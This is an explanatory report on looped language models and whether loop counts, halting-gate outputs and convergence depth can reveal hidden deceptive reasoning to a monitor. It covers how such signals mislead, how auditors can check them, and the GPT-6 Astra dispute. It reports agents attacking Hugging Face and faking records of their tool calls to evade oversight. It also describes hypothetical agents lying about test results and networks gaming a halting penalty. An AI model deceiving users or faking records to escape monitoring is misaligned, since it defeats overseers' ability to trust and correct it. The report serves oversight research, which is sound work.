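# Loop counts and halting behaviour as evidence of hidden reasoning in language models

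## What a looped model is and why its loop count might reveal something

A looped language model, also called a recurrent-depth model, runs the same block of layers several times before it produces each piece of text. Most language models run each layer once. The repeated passes, called loops, work on lists of numbers rather than words, so they don't appear in the output. An engineer with access to the running model can still record how many loops it made (its loop count) and how the numbers changed from one loop to the next. A monitor, a person or program that watches a model for misconduct, might take an unusually high count as a sign that the model was working on something it never wrote down, such as a plan to deceive its user.

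### Layers, internal states and written reasoning

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers called the token's internal state, which has 2,048 entries in the small research models called Ouro. The state then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens (a step called attention) and transforms the result using the model's parameters, which are numbers fixed during training. After the last layer, an output step converts the state into a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The system picks one, adds it to the text and starts again from the first layer.

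An ordinary model therefore does the same number of steps for an easy token as for a hard one. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* puts a modern frontier model at around 100 layers. If a problem needs more sequential steps than that, the model has to do some of them in text, which reasoning models do by writing a chain of thought before they answer. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, gives the example of a model asked for two numbers with a sum of 10 and a product of 21. It tries 5 and 5, finds that the product is 25, and moves on to 3 and 7. Each token the model writes goes back in as input, so the text works as a scratch pad.

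The chain of thought also gives people something to read. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that in an ordinary model, long serial reasoning, where each step depends on the one before, must pass through the chain of thought. The most severe harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, would probably require such reasoning, so a monitor has a fair chance of finding the plan in the chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading the reasoning can catch far more misbehaviour than watching actions and outputs alone. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and much of what people know about the attack comes from the agents' chains of thought, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*.

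Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. No one has established that the written reasoning fully tracks the model's underlying computation, and badly designed training could reward a model for writing misleading reasoning.

### What the loop adds

Huginn, a research model with 3.5 billion parameters, shows the usual layout. It has eight layers. The first two run once and prepare the input, the middle four form the block that repeats, and the last two run once and prepare the output. Its developers varied the loop count at random during training, around an average of 32. The total number of layers a token passes through, with repeats counted, is the model's effective depth:

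effective depth = layers before the loop + (layers in the block × loops) + layers after the loop

At 32 loops, Huginn's effective depth is 2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132 layers. Whoever runs the model can choose a different loop count. Eight loops give a depth of 36 and 64 loops give 260, using the same eight stored layers.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained and released a model with a simpler layout, Ouro-2.6B, in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*. All 48 of its layers are inside the loop, which runs four times, so its effective depth is 48 × 4 = 192. Looping is attractive because it lets a model perform well with fewer parameters. Zhu and colleagues report that their models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters match ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion on most benchmarks. Looping saves less computation. Raschka finds that Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs 22 layers twice, takes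 about as much computation to run as a model with 44 separate layers.

The looping happens within a single token. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) explains that nothing passes from one token to the next beyond what an ordinary model already passes through attention. Effective depth therefore still limits how much sequential work the model can do between two written tokens, but looping raises that limit. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the worry with invented numbers. Suppose a harmful plan takes 1,000 layers' worth of processing. A 100-layer model has to write down intermediate results, and a reader can catch one of them. A model that ran the same 100 layers ten times could finish the plan before writing anything.

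On this view, a 32-layer model looped twice is no more worrying than a 64-layer model run once. That seems right but incomplete, because nobody can add layers to an ordinary model after training, whereas a looped model may work with a higher loop count after little or no retraining.

But looping also gives a monitor more to examine. An ordinary model runs every token through the same 64 layers, so there is no difference in effort between tokens to measure. If a looped model can vary its number of loops, the loop count provides such a measure. Even when the count is fixed, a monitor can inspect the model's state after each loop. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* that every loop ends at the same place in the network. An observer can therefore pass the state after any loop to the model's own output step and see which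 token it would have produced at that point. The sequence of states, one per loop, is the token's trajectory.

### How the prompt enters, and who sets the loop count

Looped models differ in how the prompt reaches the loop. In a carry loop, such as Ouro's, the prompt enters once, as the starting state, and each later loop works only from the state the previous one produced. In a re-read loop, such as Huginn's, the state starts as random noise and the model supplies the prompt again at every loop. Olszowiec and colleagues showed the effect of this difference by adding noise to the starting state. Noise four times the size of the state reduced every carry model they tested to broken or unrelated text, but noise fifty times the size of the state left the re-read models' output largely unaffected.

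The two designs are also trained differently, which affects what counts as odd behaviour. Ouro's developers trained it to predict the next token within four loops. Developers of re-read models vary the loop count at random during training, which pushes the model towards predicting the same token from any starting point, given enough loops. Olszowiec and colleagues called a state settled when its last steps were less than a quarter the size of its first ones. By that test, 98–100% of tokens settled in the three re-read models and only 10–19% in Ouro-1.4B, the smaller Ouro. A monitor that flagged every unsettled state would therefore flag most of Ouro-1.4B's tokens.

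The six designs below come from their study, with effective depths worked out from the formula above.

| Model | Loop type | Layers before / in block / after | Loops in training | Effective depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | carry | 0 / 24 / 0 | 4 | 96 |
| Ouro-2.6B | carry | 0 / 48 / 0 | 4 | 192 |
| LoopUS-1.7B | carry | 2 / 25 / 1 | up to 20 | up to 503 |
| Parcae-1.3B | re-read | 8 / 8 / 8 | 8 on average | 80 |
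| Rec-OLMo | re-read | 4 / 6 / 4 | 16 on average | 104 |
| Huginn | re-read | 2 / 4 / 2 | 32 on average | 132 |

Looped models also differ in whether the loop count varies from token to token when the model is in use. Nanbeige always runs two loops, whether or not it is being honest, so a monitor would learn nothing from its loop count. Other designs set the number for each token. In the Universal Transformer (2018), a small trained component called a halting gate can end the looping early for some tokens and let others continue. In Mixture-of-Recursions (2025), a small trained router can send each token through one, two or three passes. Huginn can either run a number of loops fixed by the operator or stop once successive predictions barely differ.

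Zhu and colleagues gave Ouro a halting gate so that it would run fewer loops on easy inputs and more on hard ones. But Raschka notes that the released code appears to run all four loops every time and to use the gate only to pick which loop supplies the output.

### From a high loop count to a suspicion of deceit

The question became pressing in September 2026, when the press reported that OpenAI had built looping into GPT-6 Astra. Kahn (2026) wrote in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* that several safety experts feared other companies would copy the technique and take it further. OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and stressed the need for auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

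Loop counts are an obvious candidate for such a method. Imagine a coding agent that has just run a set of tests. Its user asks whether they all passed, the agent answers "Yes", and the log shows that the model spent far more loops on that token than it usually does. To get from there to an accusation, a monitor has to make four inferences:

1. More loops mean that more computation went into the token.
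2. More computation means harder reasoning.
3. The reasoning was harder than the visible task needs.
4. The surplus was deceptive planning, for instance working out whether the user would catch a lie.

Any of the four inferences could be wrong even if the others are right, and the later sections test them. The whole argument is also less likely to be right than any single inference in it. If each inference had an 80% chance of being right, given that the ones before it were right, the chance that all four were right would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

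More loops mean more computation almost by definition, since each extra loop through Ouro-2.6B runs another 48 layers. But a recorded loop count is misleading if it differs from the number of loops that ran. If the gate in Ouro's released code picks the second loop's output after all four have run, a log of the gate's choices would show two loops for a token that received four. Also, a loop that leaves the state almost unchanged adds computation but achieves little.

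Some evidence links extra computation to harder reasoning. Zhu and colleagues found that looping greatly improves performance on tasks where the model has to combine facts, but does not increase how many facts it can store, which stays at roughly two bits per parameter. Similarly, by Raschka's account, Huginn's score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, largely levels off after about eight loops, while its scores on school mathematics and programming problems benefit from more. But these are averages over whole benchmarks, and a monitor has to judge single tokens. A token might take extra loops because it is part of an unfamiliar file name. It is also unclear whether the loops amount to step-by-step reasoning. Olszowiec and colleagues cite earlier work that decoded Huginn's states loop by loop and found no clear hidden chain of thought.

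To tell whether the reasoning was harder than the task needs, a monitor must know how much reasoning the task needs. Reading a test log, as in the example, is usually simple. But if the log lists three skipped tests and one that failed and then passed on a second run, "Did they all pass?" is a hard question for an honest agent too. Someone has to supply a baseline from comparable innocent requests, and the monitor's conclusion will depend heavily on which requests count as comparable.

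The inference from surplus effort to deceptive planning looks the weakest of the four. An agent might use surplus loops to double-check, find a tactful way to give bad news, or decide whether a request is safe to answer. None of this is misconduct, even if it doesn't appear in the reply.

A normal loop count may also be weak evidence that nothing is wrong, because deception may not require extra loops. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* draws this lesson from the Hugging Face attack, in which agents faked records of their own tool calls (the commands they send to other software). Its author had assumed that escaping oversight would take elaborate planning that the agent never wrote down, but now thinks an agent may need only enough hidden reasoning to devise such a fake, which it could then use to gain more unmonitored thinking time.

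## Choosing which signal to record

The monitor in the coding-agent example recorded only the loop count for the token "Yes". A looped model produces several other numbers that a monitor could record, and they can support different conclusions about the same token. The invented figures below follow that "Yes" through four loops. To keep the arithmetic short, they assume that "Yes" and "No" are the only possible tokens.

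| After loop | Probability of "Yes" | Probability of "No" | KL divergence from previous loop | Halting probability | Chance of stopping here | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | – | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.081 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.226 | 0.6 | 0.378 | 0.748 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.0006 | – | 0.252 | 1 |

### The loop count and the halting gate

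The loop count is the easiest signal to record, but its meaning depends on the rule that ended the looping. Pagadala (2026) confirmed in *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* that Ouro's released code runs every loop regardless of the halting gate's value. The log should therefore record both the number of loops run and which loop supplied the output.

Where a gate does end the looping, the count comes from a short calculation. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, write eₜ for the gate's output after loop t. This is the halting probability: the chance of stopping at loop t, given that the model has not stopped already. To get qₜ, the overall chance of stopping at loop t, multiply eₜ by the chance of having got that far:

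qₜ = eₜ × (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − eₜ₋₁)

The last loop takes whatever probability remains, so that the total is 1. With halting probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 and a maximum of four loops:

- q₁ = 0.1
- q₂ = 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27
- q₃ = 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.378
- q₄ = 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.252

The model adds these up and stops at the first loop where the sum reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 it stops at loop 3, where the sum is 0.748, and with a threshold of 0.9 it continues to loop 4. The token and the gate's outputs are the same in both cases, so the loop count depends partly on the operator's threshold. Even raising the threshold from 0.74 to 0.75 would add a loop here. Zhu and colleagues say that an operator might use one threshold everywhere, tune it for each task, or add a minimum and maximum number of loops. If a coding service and a chat service use different thresholds,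 a monitor may learn nothing about the models' reasoning from a difference between their loop counts.

Other rules turn the same gate outputs into different counts. Olszowiec and colleagues count a gate as firing at the first loop from which its output stays above 0.5. A gate that outputs 0.4 after every loop never fires by that rule, but its cumulative probability of stopping reaches 0.64 at loop 2, so a model that stops when this probability passes 0.5 would stop there. Some designs reverse the scale. In Fu, You and colleagues' *Think-at-Hard* (2026), the component outputs the probability of continuing, and the model stops when that falls below a threshold.

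A monitor can record the gate's outputs directly so that the signal doesn't depend on the threshold. To get a single number, it can calculate the expected stopping loop, which is the average of the loop numbers weighted by the probability of stopping at each: (1 × 0.10) + (2 × 0.27) + (3 × 0.378) + (4 × 0.252) = 2.78. This average also has a weakness, found in the earliest work on learned halting, which is described below.

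### Convergence depth

Instead of using the gate, a monitor can measure the convergence depth, which is the first loop after which the output, or the state, no longer changes by more than a set amount.

The usual measure of change in the output is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. For each possible next token v, take the natural logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, multiply by the new probability, and add up the results:

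KL(pₜ ‖ pₜ₋₁) = Σ pₜ(v) × ln(pₜ(v) / pₜ₋₁(v))

The result is zero if nothing has changed. Between loops 2 and 3 in the table, it is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.226. Between loops 3 and 4 it is only 0.00057.

The cut-off determines whether this token counts as converged. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (Logan, 2026) used 0.001, which would put the token's convergence depth at loop 3. Huginn's developers used 0.0005, and under that cut-off the token has not converged within four loops. So this signal depends on a cut-off too, but a monitor that stores the divergences can apply any cut-off afterwards.

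Two smaller choices also change the recorded depth. A system that stops on convergence has to run loop 4 to check that loop 3 was enough, so its loop count will be one higher than the convergence depth. It also stops at the first small change, whereas *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) requires the change to stay small for all the remaining loops observed. If a token's state pauses and then starts moving again, the first rule gives an earlier depth than the second. The second rule seems better for a monitor, which should detect renewed movement, but it only works if the model kept looping past the pause.

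*Part II* measures change in the state rather than the output, with a cut-off of 2% relative change per loop. It found that tokens in the same text converge at different depths in Huginn, and that later tokens can converge before earlier ones. The correlation between a token's position and its convergence depth was only 0.14, which is useful for a monitor because the signal does not simply measure how far into the text the model is.

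Logan tracked both kinds of change in a small re-read model trained with about eight loops on average. Between loops 2 and 8, the average KL divergence fell from 0.39 to 0.00054, and the average change in state fell from 24.7 to 0.90. At loop 6, 73% of tokens were still above the KL cut-off, compared with 33% at loop 7 and 10% at loop 8. The median token's convergence depth was therefore about six.

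The two measures fell together on average, but they can differ for a single token. The output step uses the state only to predict the next token, but later tokens can also draw on it through attention. If a model were preparing something for use several tokens later, its state might keep changing while its next-token prediction stayed the same. The KL divergence would not show this. The change in state would, but it would also include changes that have no effect on the text, so it makes sense to record both.

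### The decision loop and the number of flips

The decision loop is the first loop from which the most likely next token stays the same to the end. In the table it is loop 2, because "Yes" overtakes "No" there and stays ahead. The flip count is the number of times the most likely token changes, which is one in the table.

The decision loop and the flip count are worth recording together, because only the flip count separates a late change from going back and forth. A token whose leading candidate goes "No", "No", "Yes", "Yes" has a decision loop of 3 and one flip. For "Yes", "No", "Yes", "Yes", the decision loop is still 3, but there are two flips. In the tests by Olszowiec and colleagues, average flips per token ranged from 0.15 for Rec-OLMo on arithmetic to 1.72 for Huginn on a mixture of harmful and harmless requests.

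Neither signal measures the size of a change. A rise in the probability of "Yes" from 0.49 to 0.51 can produce a flip, but a rise from 0.51 to 0.99 cannot. In the table, 74% of the total KL divergence comes after the decision loop. This is fairly typical, as Olszowiec and colleagues found averages of 73–88% in the Ouro models, Parcae and Rec-OLMo. Most answer tokens in these models also have a decision loop of 1, so the decision loop can vary little.

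In practice, researchers also can't identify the decision loop until the last loop has run, and running one more could change which loop that is.

### Where learned halting came from

The halting gate is older than today's language models. In *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Graves (2016) added a halting unit to networks that read a sequence one item at a time. After each step the unit output a number between 0 and 1, and the network stopped once the sum of those numbers reached 0.99. With outputs of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, it would stop at step 3, and its answer would be an average of the three steps' answers, weighted by those outputs.

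Graves tested whether networks could decide if a list of up to 64 values contained an odd number of ones. Networks without adaptive halting got almost 40% of cases wrong, not much better than guessing. Adaptive halting brought the average error below 5%, as long as the penalty for computation time was small. Graves had to set that penalty by hand, and the networks' behaviour was quite sensitive to it.

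Graves also tried penalising the expected stopping time instead of the full running time, but the networks learned to keep the expected time short while running many more steps. They set the first halting value just below the threshold, kept the next ones at zero, and produced a high value only at the final step. They also made the late steps' contributions to the blended answer much larger, so that those steps still counted. No one had trained the networks to conceal anything. A monitor that records the expected stopping loop should therefore also record the actual loop count.

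*PonderNet* (Banino, Balaguer and Blundell, 2021) introduced the version of the gate used in the worked example, where each output is the chance of stopping at that step if the network hasn't stopped already. PonderNet's answer comes from a single step rather than a blend of several. The network stops at random according to these chances, so the token in the table would stop at loop 1 in a tenth of runs and at loop 4 in a quarter of them. A monitor would have to treat some of the variation in such a model's loop counts as chance.

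PonderNet also replaced the time penalty with a training term that favours a typical number of steps chosen by the designer. That choice did not fully determine how many steps the networks used. On the odd-or-even problem, networks encouraged to take ten steps settled at about three, and in a separate test they used about five on inputs longer than any in their training.

Huginn, released in 2025, has no gate and can use the KL divergence between loops as its stopping rule instead.

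Ouro, released later that year, reintroduced the gate and trained it in two stages. In the first, Zhu and colleagues trained the gate and the language model together. Without a safeguard, this tends to produce a gate that always chooses the last loop. Later loops usually predict better at first, so training shifts the gate towards the last loop, which then gets more of the training and improves further. To prevent this, they added a reward for spreading the stopping probability over several loops.

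In the second stage they froze the language model and trained only the gate. For each loop after the first, they calculated how much that loop had reduced the error in predicting the next token. They then turned this improvement, I, into a target for the probability of continuing:

target = σ(50 × (I − 0.005))

Here σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. An improvement of 0.1 gives a target of 0.99. The formula counts a loop that made things worse as an improvement of zero, which gives the lowest target, 0.44. The strongest stopping signal in these targets is therefore a halting probability of 0.56. Treating 0.56 as undecided would misinterpret this gate, and a rule that requires values well above 0.5 might not trigger before the last loop.

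### How the gate shapes what it reports on

A gate trained jointly with a model does more than decide when to stop. During joint training, each loop makes its own prediction of the next token, and the total error is an average weighted by the gate's stopping chances:

total error = q₁ × (error at loop 1) + q₂ × (error at loop 2) + …

With the chances in the table, an error at loop 3 counts almost four times as much as one at loop 1, so the model gets more training in predicting well at loop 3. Changing the gate during training would change which states become useful, and so change the trajectory.

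Popescu and colleagues separated these two effects using small models trained on arithmetic in which numbers wrap round to 0 after 22. They trained some models with a gate, and others with fixed weights for each loop and no gate. They then ran all six loops regardless of any stopping rule. In the pair of models they timed, the one with fixed weights got 100% of the answers right and the one trained with a gate got 76%. Because the gate did not control when these runs stopped, the gap must come from what the models had learned.

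Popescu and colleagues also froze trained models and fitted new gates to them. The new gates could stop early with little loss of accuracy on a model trained with fixed weights, but a new gate did no better than the original on a model trained with its own gate. They conclude that the problem lay mainly in the trajectory that joint training had produced, rather than in the gate's ability to read it. They tested only tiny models on an artificial task, and could not repeat the experiment on Ouro because that would have required retraining it.

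In a jointly trained model, the gate and the convergence depth are not independent evidence, so if both are high for a token, the second adds less than it seems to. What a monitor needs to do after an update also depends on which parts were retrained. If developers retrain the gate and model together, the normal range of every signal may shift. Retraining only the gate, as in Ouro's second stage, changes the halting probabilities but not the trajectory of a token that runs all its loops.

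Early stopping complicates this. When a token stops at loop 2, it has no loop-3 state for later tokens to attend to. The system in *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* (Moosa, Lohit and colleagues, 2026) uses the deepest state available instead. Later tokens then attend to a less processed state, so changing the stopping threshold can alter their trajectories too.

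### What each signal is evidence of

A halting probability comes from a learned stopping policy, which depends on how the gate was trained. Ouro's gate learned to continue after loops that had improved the next-token prediction. Fu and colleagues trained the gate in *Think-at-Hard* to run extra loops only where a reference model's first guess had been wrong. They trained it separately from the language model because joint training was unstable. Neither gate learned to recognise deliberation, and a high loop count suggests continued progress in Ouro and a doubtful first guess in *Think-at-Hard*.

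The timing of the decision matters as well. Moosa and colleagues built one version of their model that decides after each loop whether to stop and another that sets the number of loops in advance. The second version's loop count is a forecast based on the text so far and a few initial layers, so it cannot reflect anything that happens during the loops. On artificial tasks of known difficulty, the early decisions relied on fixed features of the input, while the loop-by-loop decisions followed the progress of the calculation more closely. A monitor looking for a plan that takes shape during looping should give little weight to a count fixed in advance.

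Convergence depth measures the computation itself. It needs no training, and Logan's version needs only a small piece of code attached to the running model. If a token runs every loop, retraining the gate cannot change its convergence depth. Convergence depth therefore looks like the better main signal, at least in models that converge. Simple measures like this also often match trained gates at choosing when to stop.

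But convergence depth needs a baseline for each model. Logan trained one model with an average of four loops and another with an average of eight, and each stopped improving at about its own training average. If that pattern holds more widely, a convergence depth of eight could be unusual in one model and normal in another. Logan offers the pattern only as a hypothesis, since the evidence comes from two small models and a comparison with Huginn. In Ouro-1.4B, most tokens never settle, so a state-based convergence depth would usually be blank, and a monitor would do better to store how much the state changes at each loop.

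A team could instead test several signals on the same cases, but which one does best may depend on how the team sets the thresholds. Pagadala compared Ouro's gate with a small trained classifier that used the model's trajectory, on 8,517 test questions. Both had to save loops without losing more than one percentage point of accuracy on the development data. Under a strict version of that rule, which allowed for sampling error, the classifier saved more loops than the gate, by 5.3% of the total loop budget. Under a looser version, the gate saved more, by 2.2%. Pagadala was testing how to save computation rather than how to catch misconduct, but the choice of threshold rule could easily change which alarm does best too. A team should settle on its method for setting thresholds before it compares signals.

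### What to log for each token, and the cost

Someone can work out all the signals above, at any threshold, from a fairly small record:

- the number of loops run, and the loop that supplied the output
- the gate's output after each loop, with the threshold and any limits on the loop count in force at the time
- the most likely token after each loop
- the KL divergence and the relative change in state between each loop and the next
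- the versions of the model and gate, plus the random seed if the model starts its loops from noise

The last item needs recording only once per answer. For a four-loop Ouro model, the other items come to about 16 numbers per token, or 64 bytes at four bytes each, so an answer of 1,000 tokens would need 64 kilobytes. Storing the full states of Ouro-1.4B, which has four states of 2,048 entries per token, would take about 16 kilobytes per token at two bytes per entry, or 16 megabytes for the same answer. Huginn's states have 5,280 entries, so at 32 loops the answer would need about 340 megabytes. Most operators would probably keep full states only for a sample of answers, or for those that had already triggered an alarm.

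Computing time varies more. The change in state takes almost no time to compute, since it only compares two lists of numbers. The KL divergence requires the output step to run after every loop. In Logan's small model, this step takes about 28 million multiplications, roughly twice as many as the loop itself. The output step should be much smaller relative to a loop in larger models. Pagadala's classifier, which needed similar calculations, added 1.4–5% of one loop's time on Ouro-1.4B, but it made one decision per question rather than one per generated token.

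The larger overhead may come from running extra loops. Finding the decision loop, or checking that a token has stayed converged, requires running the model past the point where it could have stopped. Popescu and colleagues estimate that stopping early with the gate makes Ouro-1.4B 1.24 to 1.58 times as fast on four benchmarks. An operator who ran every loop for monitoring would lose that speedup. Ouro's released code already runs every loop, so it has no such speedup to lose.

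The operator can also take the measurements later. Olszowiec and colleagues let each model finish its answer, then ran the prompt and answer through it again and recorded every loop in a single pass. This doesn't interfere with the live system and lets the operator choose which answers to examine. However, the replay has to use the same starting noise and stopping points as the original run. If the live model stopped early and the replay runs every loop, later tokens will attend to different states, and the log won't match what the live model computed.

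## Checking that a deployed system produces the signal at all

A team that plans to log loop counts should first check that the deployed system varies them, because many looped models run the same number of loops for every token. If the count is 4 in every row of the log, no threshold on the count can separate an honest "Yes" from a deceptive one.

### Where the variation disappears

Serving software can remove variation in loop counts that a model's designers intended. Ouro has a halting gate, but in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) ran it on vLLM, a program for serving language models that does not support the per-token gate. Every token therefore went through every loop, which means four loops at the default setting. An engineer who knew only Ouro's design would expect the counts to vary from one to four.

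Ouro's released code also runs every loop, but if the operator sets an exit threshold, it takes each token's output from the loop that the gate picks, whereas vLLM always takes it from the last loop. The same model could then write different text for the same prompt, so a baseline collected on one system might not hold on the other.

Fixed depth is convenient because graphics processors work fastest when they do the same operation on many tokens at once, and a token that leaves the loop early breaks up the group. Variable depth caused trouble even in Ouro's training. Its developers gained little from reinforcement learning, in which a model generates practice answers and is rewarded for the good ones. According to Popescu and colleagues, the developers partly blamed a mismatch between the gate, which makes the depth vary, and the fast software for generating practice answers, which assumes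 a fixed depth. Other developers could avoid the problem by giving up variable depth.

The team can check for variation with little effort by sending a few hundred prompts of mixed difficulty through the production system, rather than a research copy, and tabulating the loop counts. It should repeat the check whenever the serving software changes, even if the model stays the same.

### When tokens compete for loops

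Mixture-of-Recursions does vary the loop count, but in one version of the design, each pass has room for a limited number of tokens. The router scores the tokens before each pass, and only the highest-scoring ones continue. Suppose a passage has nine tokens, and the three passes have room for nine, six and three. A token that scores 0.7 before the third pass will get that pass if no more than two others score higher. If three others score 0.8, a token with the same 0.7 score stops after two passes.

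The passage uses 9 + 6 + 3 = 18 loops regardless of its content, an average of two per token. An agent planning a deception throughout the passage could not raise that average. Only the distribution of loops among its tokens can change, so a monitor would have to compare each token with its neighbours.

A model that writes one token at a time can't rank a token against others it has yet to write. The designers therefore trained the router to predict whether the ranking would select a token, so that a fixed cut-off can replace the ranking when the model is in use. The model then meets the quota only approximately, but the quota still affects the counts because the router learned to score tokens under it. Another version of the design sets each token's number of passes at the start and uses a training penalty to keep the groups of tokens with the same number of passes roughly equal in size.

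For a model of this kind, it makes sense to log the router's score as well as the loop count. A token that missed its third pass only because other tokens scored higher would still have a score of 0.7.

### What remains at a fixed depth

A team can calculate convergence depth and the decision loop from logged states in a fixed-depth model, because neither depends on the model stopping early. Running every loop helps, because the log then includes the later states for every token.

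Pagadala worked this way, storing a full four-loop record for each question and then calculating where each stopping rule would have ended the looping. On 600 questions, Pagadala also ran the model with the stopping rules active, and every stopping point and answer matched the calculation. But this test involved only one stopping decision per multiple-choice question. In generated text, an early stop can change the states of later tokens, so the match may not be exact.

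Anyone who has the states and the gate's parameters can also compute the gate's outputs later, even if the serving program never ran the gate. Ouro's gate multiplies each entry of the state by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

The number of loops still limits what a monitor can learn. Four loops give three changes between successive states, but Nanbeige's two loops give only one. A monitor of Nanbeige could check whether the second loop changed the most likely token, and by how much, but it couldn't check whether the change lasted, because there is no third loop.

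### Who has access to the signal

All of this assumes access to the running model, which most people who want to judge a commercial system don't have.

| Evidence | Developer | Auditor | Outside user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop limit and stopping rule | yes | if the developer discloses them | only if published |
| Loops run for each token | yes, if logged | if the developer shares the logs | no |
| State after each loop | yes, if saved | if the developer shares the states or runs a replay | no |
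| Chain of thought | yes | sometimes | often only a summary |
| Response time | yes | yes | yes, mixed with other delays |

An auditor's access to a model can be limited. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the access two outside groups had before the model's release. One of them, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had a near-final version for three days and could read its chain of thought on two of those days. Apollo had no access to the chain of thought of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, so it compared how often Astra mentioned being tested with the rate for the older GPT-5.5.

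The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran four tests of Astra's monitorability but could not complete any in which the model acted as an agent. On long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries AISI expected were missing. The card's description of the two groups' access does not mention loop counts or internal states.

An auditor could test a loop-based monitor without a copy of the model. The developer could run the auditor's prompts and return the small per-token record described in the previous section. The auditor would have to trust that the record was accurate, but timing offers a partial check.

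### What response times reveal

Running fewer loops takes less time. Popescu and colleagues report that on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, Ouro-1.4B took 99.1 milliseconds per example when it ran four loops and 69.3 milliseconds when the gate stopped it after an average of 2.80 loops. Both figures work out to about 24.8 milliseconds per loop.

That relationship may be less neat in practice. Popescu and colleagues describe their Ouro times as measured in one part of the paper and estimated in another. All of them are within half a percent of the average loop count multiplied by a fixed time per loop, so some may have been calculated rather than measured. In their tiny arithmetic model, cutting the average from 6 loops to 1.26 reduced the time by only about a quarter, from 0.066 to 0.049 milliseconds. With one stopping rule, the model averaged 5.80 loops but took longer than when it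 ran all six, because checking the rule also takes time.

An auditor with an otherwise idle machine could use timing to check logged loop counts. The auditor would run one prompt with the loop limit set to one, two, three and four, and see whether the time rose by a similar amount at each step. If the logged count fell but the time didn't, the system would probably be running every loop, as Ouro's released code does.

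An outside user has much less evidence, since other things affect running time far more than the loop count does. With four loops, Ouro-1.4B took 79.9 milliseconds per example on CommonsenseQA and 616.2 on ARC-Challenge, where each prompt included 25 worked examples. In Pagadala's study, which used a different set-up, the same model also took 79.9 milliseconds on CommonsenseQA, but with only one loop.

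Batching makes the problem worse. Commercial services usually process many users' requests together, and the simplest way to batch a looped model is to hold the whole batch until its slowest token finishes. Suppose 32 tokens share a batch and each has a 70% chance of stopping before the fourth loop. The chance that all 31 of a token's neighbours stop early is 0.7³¹, or about 1 in 60,000, so the batch almost always runs all four loops whether or not the user's own token needs them. A system could instead remove finished tokens and fill their places, but the time would still depend on other users' requests.

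With a reasoning model, the user also waits while the model writes a chain of thought of unknown length. Turning off the written reasoning would remove this variation, but OpenAI has no plans to offer that setting for Astra.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On September 1, 2026, The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in Astra. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes the article, in which Amir Efrati cited a person with knowledge of the model's development. Efrati wrote that the technique would make Astra and similar models reveal less of their thinking. He said this was not necessarily a significant problem in Astra itself, but people inside OpenAI and elsewhere worried about developers taking the technique further.

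Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied about four hours later that the depth of computation in the company's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny using recurrence, as Hashim (2026) points out in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* When Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it back to Pachocki's post. Kahn reports that Pachocki promised to share more about the architecture later.

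Pachocki's figure limits Astra's effective depth but does not determine the loop count. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's number of layers, but if it was 100, Astra's effective depth could be as high as 200, which might mean 50 layers run four times, 100 layers run twice or 200 layers run once. Some outside commentators put Astra at three to four loops, but this is a guess based on Pachocki's figure and an assumption about how many layers the model stores, and OpenAI has not confirmed it.

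The system card, published on September 3, gives no loop count in its chapter on monitorability. OpenAI writes there that it is "quite confident" that Astra's greater control over its chain of thought is not specifically due to "any architectural changes", but does not list those changes. The card's change log, which runs to September 29, records no additions about architecture. OpenAI does not appear to have published a loop count for the later GPT-6.2 Astra either.

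Researchers disagree about how firmly to state that Astra is looped. Wang and colleagues call it speculation and Raschka refers to rumours, while *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* treats it as fact. Tomek Korbak of OpenAI wrote that it would be a dark day when a leading company trained a "recurrent (or otherwise unmonitorable)" model at the largest scale, and that this day had not come. Taken literally, his post contradicts the report that Astra is looped, but he may have meant a stronger kind of recurrence, in which the model could reason indefinitely without writing anything. Some looping in Astra seems likely, given the report and Pachocki's failure to deny it, but the public evidence is thin.

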